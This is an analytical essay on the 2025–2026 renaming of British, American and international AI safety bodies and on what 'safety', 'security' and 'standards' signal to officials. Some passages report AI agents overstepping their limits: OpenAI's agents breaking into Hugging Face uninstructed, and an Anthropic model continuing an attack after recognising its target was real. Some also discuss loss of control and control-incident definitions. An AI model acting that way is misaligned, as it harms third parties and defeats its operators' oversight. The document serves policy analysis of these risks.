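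On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about loss of control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they remained "highly uncertain". They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Under loss of control, the founding paper of 2023 had suggested tracking whether AI could be used to build more powerful AI.

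## The US and international renamings

Three days before Britain renamed its institute, US Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". He said that had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", and that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) interpreted him as putting innovation above both regulation and international agreements.

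JD Vance said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). He also compared AI to the steam engine and promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). According to the Associated Press (2025), more than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the US and Britain did not.

*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an opinion piece that welcomed the speech, quotes Vance as adding that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The reliable power plants he wanted would need safety in the engineers' sense, but he seems to have been using the word to mean a cautious attitude to regulation, which is neither the nuclear sense nor any of the AI definitions.

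### The titles of the summits

The host governments had dropped "safety" from the summits' titles before Vance complained about the word. Britain called the Bletchley Park meeting of November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. The next one, in May 2024, was the AI Seoul Summit, although the governments there still issued a statement on "AI Safety Science". France then chose "AI Action Summit" for Paris, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

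Donald Trump's administration can't have caused the first two title changes. Joe Biden was still president during the Seoul summit, and France had announced its summit's title before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The titles also reflect what four hosts wanted to discuss, so they are weak evidence of any joint decision to abandon safety.

### The US institute becomes a centre

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and standards.

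Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and said "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Lutnick may have meant that the old standards were a pretext and the new ones would be genuine, but he gave no example of either kind.

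His department listed six tasks for the centre. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but most of the tasks concern security in one of its three AI senses:

| Task | Connection with security |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Protecting AI systems |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Misuse and national security |
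| Compare American and adversaries' AI, and follow the adoption of foreign systems | National security, as competition between states |
| Look for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Protecting users from hostile states |
| Develop tests with other departments, including defence and the intelligence agencies | National security |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards | None directly |

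From the name alone, a reader would probably guess the last task and half of the first. The US Department of Commerce used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The department's examples of "demonstrable risks" include neither loss of control nor ordinary accidents. The centre was to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, so an American model that had learned to deceive its developer would not clearly qualify. Officials could still have tested for this, since the department introduced its examples with "such as". In his Munich speech, Peter Kyle had warned about losing control of AI, but Lutnick said nothing similar.

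In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov nevertheless expected the centre to keep evaluating "system safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. The centre kept its predecessor's agreements with developers but later renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release.

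### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, in the last weeks of Biden's presidency. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They used "AI safety" more than a dozen times in a mission statement of about a page, without defining it. They planned to work together on risk research, testing, guidance for interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every stage of development.

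In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust a necessity and talked about unlocking AI's benefits.

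This explains why the members added "measurement" but not why they removed "safety". The network could have worked on measurement under its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and testing was already one of its four priorities. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* presented the removal as the main news.

A neutral title was practical because "AI Safety Institutes" no longer described two of the most prominent members. The British one now had "Security" in its name and the American one had "Standards and Innovation". Choosing between "safety" and "security" would have favoured one government's vocabulary. "Measurement" avoids that choice and is easier to translate into languages that have one word for both ideas. It may also have helped to keep the Americans in the network, since their centre had orders to resist foreign regulation and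 measuring a model commits nobody to regulating it. These reasons are inferences, as the official statement does not mention them.

The narrower purpose seems to be real. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members met again in Seoul and published a document on good practice in evaluation. This is close to what the first statement promised on testing and guidance. A nuclear safety engineer would find it incomplete, because measuring a danger is only the first step towards reducing it.

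Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still had institutes with "safety" in their English titles when the network dropped the word. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British change and weeks before the San Diego meeting. India had announced one in January 2025, shortly before Kyle's speech. France founded an institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI that January too. Its name does not make clear whether accidents are included, which is often the case when the French word is used.

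The UK and US governments, which had opened the first institutes, dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and the international network they had helped to found later did the same. Other countries' institutes generally kept the word.

### The centre's work in 2026

A slide from a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI. Three concern the spread of AI and competition: helping the American economy adopt it, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking the contest with China. The other two are "secure deployment" and protecting American AI from adversaries. The tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which had been near the top of Lutnick's list, are not a separate focus area, though they may belong under secure deployment.

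In June, Trump gave the most sensitive decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The responsible departments must consult several bodies, including NIST.

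The order does not contain the word "safety". Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order made no specific provision for AI agents that break in without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face five weeks later.

In late June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law. Roll Call's headline, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), used "security" although the centre's name did not contain the word.

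The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

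In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. Either effect would matter more to the centre's work than its name.

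### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he justified the change by saying the technology is "not artificial" but "very powerful". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

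The order changes the name but not what it refers to. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, under which "super intelligence" means whatever existing law calls "artificial intelligence". That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a program that recommends films qualifies.

TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* points out that researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. An American official who wants to warn about such a system now needs another word for it. Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence", and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term.

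Agencies moved quickly. NIST staff last changed the web page *Super intelligence* (2017) on the day after the order. At NASA, senior officials pressed for faster changes and some employees were worried, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026), which drew on internal documents and recordings. CAISI became CAISSI, and its current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the same sentence as the June 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

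On the day of the order, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In the weapons programme's vocabulary, the first promise is about reliability and the second is about accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies complied. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. He had taken the same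 position in Paris.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISSI.

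The force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, so it will have to deal with both attacks and accidents. Clayton himself emphasizes competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

The new term has not been widely adopted internationally so far. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to open a channel for talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. Neither name indicates whether the talks will cover accidents or attacks.

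Within the US, the order replaced "AI" in phrases such as "AI security" but kept "security". The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that on 2 December, American cyber agencies warned that "SI" companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Officials could have published the same warning a year earlier with "AI" in place of "SI".

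### A definition of a control incident

The centre's publications under its latest name include *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued on 16 October. It gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The work was not only a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, since NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, two months before the attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

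The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it.

This definition excludes attacks. If a criminal tricks an AI agent into stealing data, the theft isn't a control incident, because an adversary directed it. Classified by cause, the document is about accidents, but the agencies issued it under the heading "Joint Cybersecurity Information". The British government made a similar choice when it put measures on loss of control into a cyber security bill.

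The agencies also describe their subject as incidents in which systems "do not act as intended or authorized". Here American officials apply surety's test of authorisation to AI without using the word "surety".

The definition fits the Hugging Face case well, where the agents went beyond the target OpenAI had given them. It applies whether or not the agents had hostile intentions, since it depends only on who gave the instruction. Anthropic's three breaches are harder to classify, because the company had instructed its models to attack something, though not the organisations they hit. Whether those attacks were "uninstructed" depends on how precisely an investigator describes them. The phrase "implicit policies" probably covers at least the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

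One of the practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, which OpenAI had not done properly when it restarted its tests in July. Another is to notify the government. Both practices are voluntary.

The centre has also continued to work on misuse. Its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about methods that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. The partnership dates from February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven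 Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model.

### Britain and the United States compared

The British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in the first half of 2025, and both kept testing whether models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks. "Security" would have described the American centre's tasks better than "standards and innovation" does. It might even have described them better than it describes the work of the British institute, which also studies over-reliance on chatbots and unstable markets.

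| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for "safety" | "Security" | "Standards" and "Innovation" |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | In the minister's speech on the day | Absent from the 2025 tasks; in guidance from October 2026 |
| Relation to industry | Tests models and advises government | Industry's "primary point of contact" in government |
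| Foreign regulation | Not part of the announced change | Opposes it where "burdensome" |

Each minister's choice of words fits his message. Kyle wanted the public to see an institute that protects them from criminals and hostile states. Lutnick was speaking to companies and had just accused earlier officials of using national security as an excuse, so putting "security" in the name would have been awkward.

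The bigger difference by late 2026 was in what the two bodies published. On 1 December the British institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The American centre was still issuing guidance, but the Associated Press had reported three weeks before the British announcement that it no longer published its research. Such secrecy is normal in security work, but the British institute released its result despite having "Security" in its name.

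## What each label signals to officials

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether officials respond differently to "safety" and "security" as labels for AI work. A researcher could send several hundred officials the same memo about AI, with "safety" in half the copies and "security" in the rest, and compare what they did next. The closest studies vary other words, or ask voters about proposals that differ in more than one word.

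### Experiments and surveys

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested messages about AI on US state legislators in late 2021. They emailed each of the roughly 7,300 legislators one of six messages, chosen at random, and invited them to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information, and a control message gave only basic facts about the think tank behind the project. The researchers counted who clicked on the material or signed up for the webinar.

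Legislators' engagement was 34% higher with stories and 28% higher with expert information than with the control message. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control message (an invented figure), about 13 would have responded to a story. Messages about ethics and society did as well as messages about economics and geopolitics, regardless of the legislator's party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

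The experiment's closest message to a security appeal was about rivalry with China, and it had no clear advantage. But the researchers grouped it with economic messages, so the effect of security alone is unknown. A click also doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and the emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Surveys of policymakers have mostly asked about topics other than these labels. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the only earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI was a survey of 690 local officials about adopting technology such as self-driving vehicles. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether AI is becoming a partisan issue, using answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states.

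*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the closest thing to a set of interviews. In it, García Martínez, a British campaigner at ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligent AI, describes her 140 introductory briefings for parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Staffers and MPs told her early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. She noticed few differences between the parties, and thought a background in computer science affected a meeting more than party did.

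The statement also says that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security", so every signatory read both words, and there is no way to tell which one helped. The people she met are also a poor sample of Parliament, because they had agreed to see a campaign group.

There is more research on voters than on officials. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found 59% support for national-security testing of the most capable models and 71% for mandatory safety testing before release. The word "safety" may not explain the 12-point difference, because only the second proposal specified mandatory tests before release, and voters may have liked that part.

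Among Republicans, 65% supported national-security testing, compared with 56% of Democrats, while 72% of each party supported safety testing. The poll included about 339 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about ten points, so the nine-point gap on national-security testing could be chance. Republicans were also more supportive of export controls and cybersecurity requirements, which makes a real difference more likely.

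Two other studies suggest that the example matters more than the label. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which people turned a dial to rate a message as they heard it. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risks failed to convince conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which had a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals. They published no sample size or scores, and they also changed other parts of the script.

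*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. These results don't show how civil servants would react to an institute's new name.

### What an official might infer from each word

Without direct evidence, the best available method is to work out what a sensible official would guess from each word, and then compare the guesses with what happened. Everything in this table is inference, based on how governments and engineers usually use the words:

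| | "Safety" | "Security" | "Standards" | "Surety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Whichever oversees the technology | Interior, defence or intelligence | Trade or industry | Defence |
| Opponent | None | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | None, except perhaps foreign competitors | Anyone who acts without authority; also accidents |
| Money and powers | A regulator's budget, with inspections and licences | A security budget, with police or emergency powers | A small budget and voluntary rules | A military budget and binding orders |
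| Publication | Publish, so that others can learn | Tell only those who need to know | Publish, because nobody can follow a secret standard | Publish the general rules and keep the details secret |

An official who made these guesses about the real institutions would often have been wrong.

Even under its old name, the British institute had none of a safety regulator's powers. "Safety" may also suggest different things in different capitals. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words tend to appear within about 15 words of "safety". They used a standard score:

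NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages containing each word, and p(x,y) is the share containing both. The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together. In EU texts, "safety" scored highest with "health" (0.52). In American texts, it scored highest with "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). In Chinese texts, *ānquán*, which covers both safety and security, scored highest with "stability" (0.24).

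Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating fundamentally different things under the same word. That is a strong conclusion to draw from which words appear near each other, and the American texts include a Joe Biden executive order that Donald Trump has since revoked. Still, the scores suggest that a European official is likely to connect "safety" with product rules, and an American one with engineering performance.

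Officials could correctly infer from the word "security" that the British institute would have new partners in policing and defence. But the institute stayed in the science department at first, gained no legal powers when it was renamed and continued to publish many of its results.

In October 2026 security officials took on more of the work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a programme against cyberattacks, including those from AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute would work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents. That task would surprise an official who expected a security body to deal only with human enemies.

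"Standards" fits the American centre's small budget, voluntary agreements and place in the Commerce Department. But it suggests openness more strongly than the other three words do, so a reader who trusted the name would not have expected the centre to stop publishing its research.

No AI body has "surety" in its name, so any claim about its effect on AI officials is inference. A Pentagon official might understand that the word includes authorisation. Most others would probably think of a guarantee, or the bond a builder buys to insure a contract.

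### The case for "security"

The best argument for a security label is that it may give an institute information it could not otherwise get. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know what terrorists have already tried and where they got stuck. Much of this is secret, and an intelligence agency will share it more readily with an organisation that has vetted staff and a purpose the agency recognises. The argument is plausible, but the British institute planned to work with sensitive information while it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

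A security body can also seek support from any government, because ministers who disagree about how far to regulate companies all accept a duty to defend the country. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, gave his annual update on threats. According to the House of Lords Library, he said that MI5, the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about how to defend the realm from autonomous AI. He might have been less likely to include a research unit with "safety" in its title.

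The institute's extra £120 million is weaker evidence. Ministers announced it on 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites over critical flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times reported. A government would have had good reason to spend more that week whatever the institute was called.

Supporters can also point to cross-party agreement in Britain, where more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). In the United States, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue (Axios, *Untangling safety from AI security is tough,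 experts say*, 2025). An official who wanted to keep testing models might reasonably have chosen a word without that association.

Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll do not seem to have objected to the word "safety", since "safety testing" was more popular than "national-security testing" in both parties. But officials answer to ministers, and a word that annoys a minister can cause trouble for officials even if voters like it.

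McCallum said in his speech that artificial intelligence "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. This is a good reply to the usual objection that security work needs an enemy. A security service that accepts McCallum's point can work on misaligned AI without first deciding whether a machine has intentions. It can also bring its habit of assuming that an opponent will adapt, which researchers need when they test a model that may be hiding something.

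### The case against it

McCallum's reply works less well when there is nothing resembling an opponent. The House of Lords Library describes "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or too hard to follow, because they trust it too much, or because their competitors have already automated. Nobody attacks anyone, and the AI doesn't try to escape. If a bank's staff approved thousands of automated loan decisions a day without reading them, an intelligence officer would have nobody to watch, but an inspector who looked at working practices might quickly see the problem.

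Axios overstates the consensus when it reports that experts agree "AI security" means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and poisoned data, because British ministers use the term for a wide range of other things. But an official who asks a specialist what "security" means may well get this narrower definition, and conclude that someone else is responsible for a model's own behaviour.

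Secrecy is a second drawback, because safety engineers learn from published accounts of accidents. Other AI developers could learn from the July 2026 attack because the companies and the outside investigators published long accounts of it. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had never heard of the attack before the session, and many were horrified. If the accounts had been classified, officials would have lost their most persuasive example as well as the technical lessons.

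Who has to report an incident matters as well. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting rules the British government was considering might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. This is natural in cyber security, where attackers are unlikely to report their own attacks. But the victim of a runaway agent may know only how the agent got in. After the attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the records showing why its agents had carried it out.

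A security label can also draw attention away from everyday harms, as happened with bias at the British institute. The message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggest this could be bad politics, since messages about jobs and children moved people most. The security label has not excluded children, because the institute works on child sexual abuse images. But the label more obviously covers a child harmed by a criminal than one who learns less because a chatbot does their homework.

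It is unclear how much of this is due to the word itself. The British institute planned research on over-reliance and unstable markets after it became a "security" body, so a determined staff can keep such subjects. But these subjects would be harder to defend in a budget meeting, where someone could fairly ask what they have to do with security.

### Khlaaf's argument about risk thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf criticised the renaming for bringing the institute closer to defence. Two months later, she and Myers West made a broader argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They claimed that talk of an arms race with China is leading governments to accept AI systems that would fail ordinary safety tests, and that this makes their countries less secure.

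Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped found the study of risk. He separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a technology is to hurt people from society's job of deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. That decision sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of ordinary life.

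Starr also thought that societies weigh harm in different ways. On what he called the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On the societal scale, the total harm matters more than how much each person suffers. He believed that military organisations and autocratic governments rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use a mixture. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that arms-race reasoning pushes democracies towards the autocratic approach, because almost any local harm looks acceptable compared with losing to China.

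Khlaaf and Myers West write that no comparable public decision has set a threshold for AI, so companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap themselves. They call the result "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit that somebody else has set. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term for something that helps to set the target. They object similarly to general tests of a model's abilities, which they compare to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will drive or fly. They include the British institute among the bodies that take this approach.

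Their example of a proper threshold is the scale of "safety integrity levels" used for protective equipment. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence and no failures, engineers would need n independent trials such that:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ about 30,000

The trials would also have to resemble real use. An AI company that reports a model's average score on a set of puzzles has not met this requirement. If a defence ministry accepts the score anyway, Khlaaf and Myers West say, it gets a system with only a "veneer of safety". The system also has new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit, because the commercial models it relies on share data and software with many outsiders. Adopting it to compete with China could therefore give China an advantage.

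No published reply to the paper has become prominent, but one objection is that secrecy and military urgency do not always produce lax limits. The American nuclear weapons programme adopted its strict limits on accidental detonations during an arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West would agree, since the Cold War is their model of how to set limits properly. But the example weakens their claim that good thresholds come from broad democratic debate, because the warhead limits are in a Pentagon manual.

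The British institute could answer that it looks for dangerous abilities and does not approve weapons or certify models as safe. It sketched a safety case for a particular setting, an agent inside an AI company, as Khlaaf and Myers West demand. Their criticism applies much more to military purchases of battlefield software than to research on jailbreaking chatbots.

Part of the paper is also out of date. In April 2025 it treated concern about autonomous AI as speculation that engineers couldn't check. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being instructed to. Traditional safety engineering would have been of some use there, but it would have needed to treat the agents' own conduct as a hazard.

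Khlaaf and Myers West's central complaint still holds. Officials who call AI a national security matter have no agreed limit on how often an agent may attack a stranger's computers before its developer must stop, and calling AI a safety matter would not give them one. Khlaaf and Myers West blame the arms-race reasoning and the missing threshold more than the word "security", so their argument is a stronger warning about military adoption than about the renaming.

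### Securitisation: does the label license exceptional measures?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. As Guo and Zhang summarise it, an issue becomes a security issue when people persuade others that it threatens something's existence and calls for extraordinary measures. On this view, a government that calls something a security threat is also asking for permission to act outside normal politics.

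*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) sets out the steps by which advanced AI becomes a security issue. A politician or official makes a "securitising move" by declaring that something threatens a "referent object", such as the nation or its government. An audience, such as Parliament or the public, then has to accept the claim and tolerate emergency measures. If nobody acts on the declaration, it remains only a securitising move.

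The same paper suggests that abstract threats are easier to securitise because people have no experience of their own to check the claim against. In Engagious' focus groups, however, conservatives dismissed abstract warnings as conjecture and took the danger seriously when they heard about a real attack.

#### Britain

British politicians have made several securitising moves. Kyle called the loss of control over AI catastrophic in the speech that announced the new name. In October 2026 Narayan said that dependence on foreign technology was "a question of national security" and promised to "use every power at our disposal", ITPro reported. A speech for a ban on superintelligent AI, quoted by Pinsent Masons, went further and presented the system itself, rather than a person, as the enemy, describing it as a rogue power in the country's data centres "under no one's command".

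That ban is the clearest request for an exceptional measure. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill defines the forbidden technology as AI that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by neutralising or getting around human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The definition depends on what a system can do and requires no hostile intent, so the bill treats as a security threat a danger that most AI definitions would class as misalignment.

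The bill had no government backing. Private members' bills rarely become law, and ministers had also rejected a "kill switch" power to turn off AI models in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored a separate amendment on AI emergencies. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* calls it the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The amendment matters mainly because of who proposed it, since a proposal from backbenchers gives the government no new power.

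In practice, ministers have kept to ordinary politics. They have spent money, set up a crime team, used AI to find flaws in government software and proposed amendments to an existing bill. According to Polo, the October package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In January 2025, a month before the renaming, the government said it intended to give the institute a basis in law, a fairly routine step, but a year later it had published no legislation to do so.

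By the theory's test, Britain has made securitizing moves and persuaded part of the audience, but it has not taken exceptional measures. The new name may have helped the institute inside government, but ministers must still consult, draft legislation and wait for parliamentary time as usual.

#### The United States

The American government, which put "standards" and "innovation" in its centre's name, has gone further. *High vs. Low AGI* counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitisation. Two other possible examples are the NSA's classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers.

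The request is the best candidate for an exceptional measure because it seems to have worked without a public law or a vote. It also affected an ally. Narayan never confirmed that the institute had lost access in general, but he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

Visa limits and classified tests are harder to judge because governments regularly restrict visas and classify documents, and the theory doesn't specify exactly when a measure becomes extraordinary. A critic could therefore call the whole American list routine, while a supporter of the theory could call almost any new rule extraordinary.

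The two governments also differ over what the threat is. British speakers usually say that AI itself, or someone using it, endangers the country, while American officials more often say that the danger is falling behind China. Exceptional measures would fall on AI developers if AI is the threat, but on foreigners if the threat is losing the race, in which case the developers become an asset to protect. The American view fits Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the classified tests but ruled out compulsory licences for American companies. It is also the reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West fear, in which a security argument lowers the demands on the technology.

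*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made a company's security failures in the Hugging Face attack seem like a strange new kind of event, when existing ideas about corporate responsibility and product safety would have covered much of it. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which published its own mistakes at length. But officials who treat AI as an extraordinary threat may overlook powers they already have, such as holding a company responsible for damage its product does to others.
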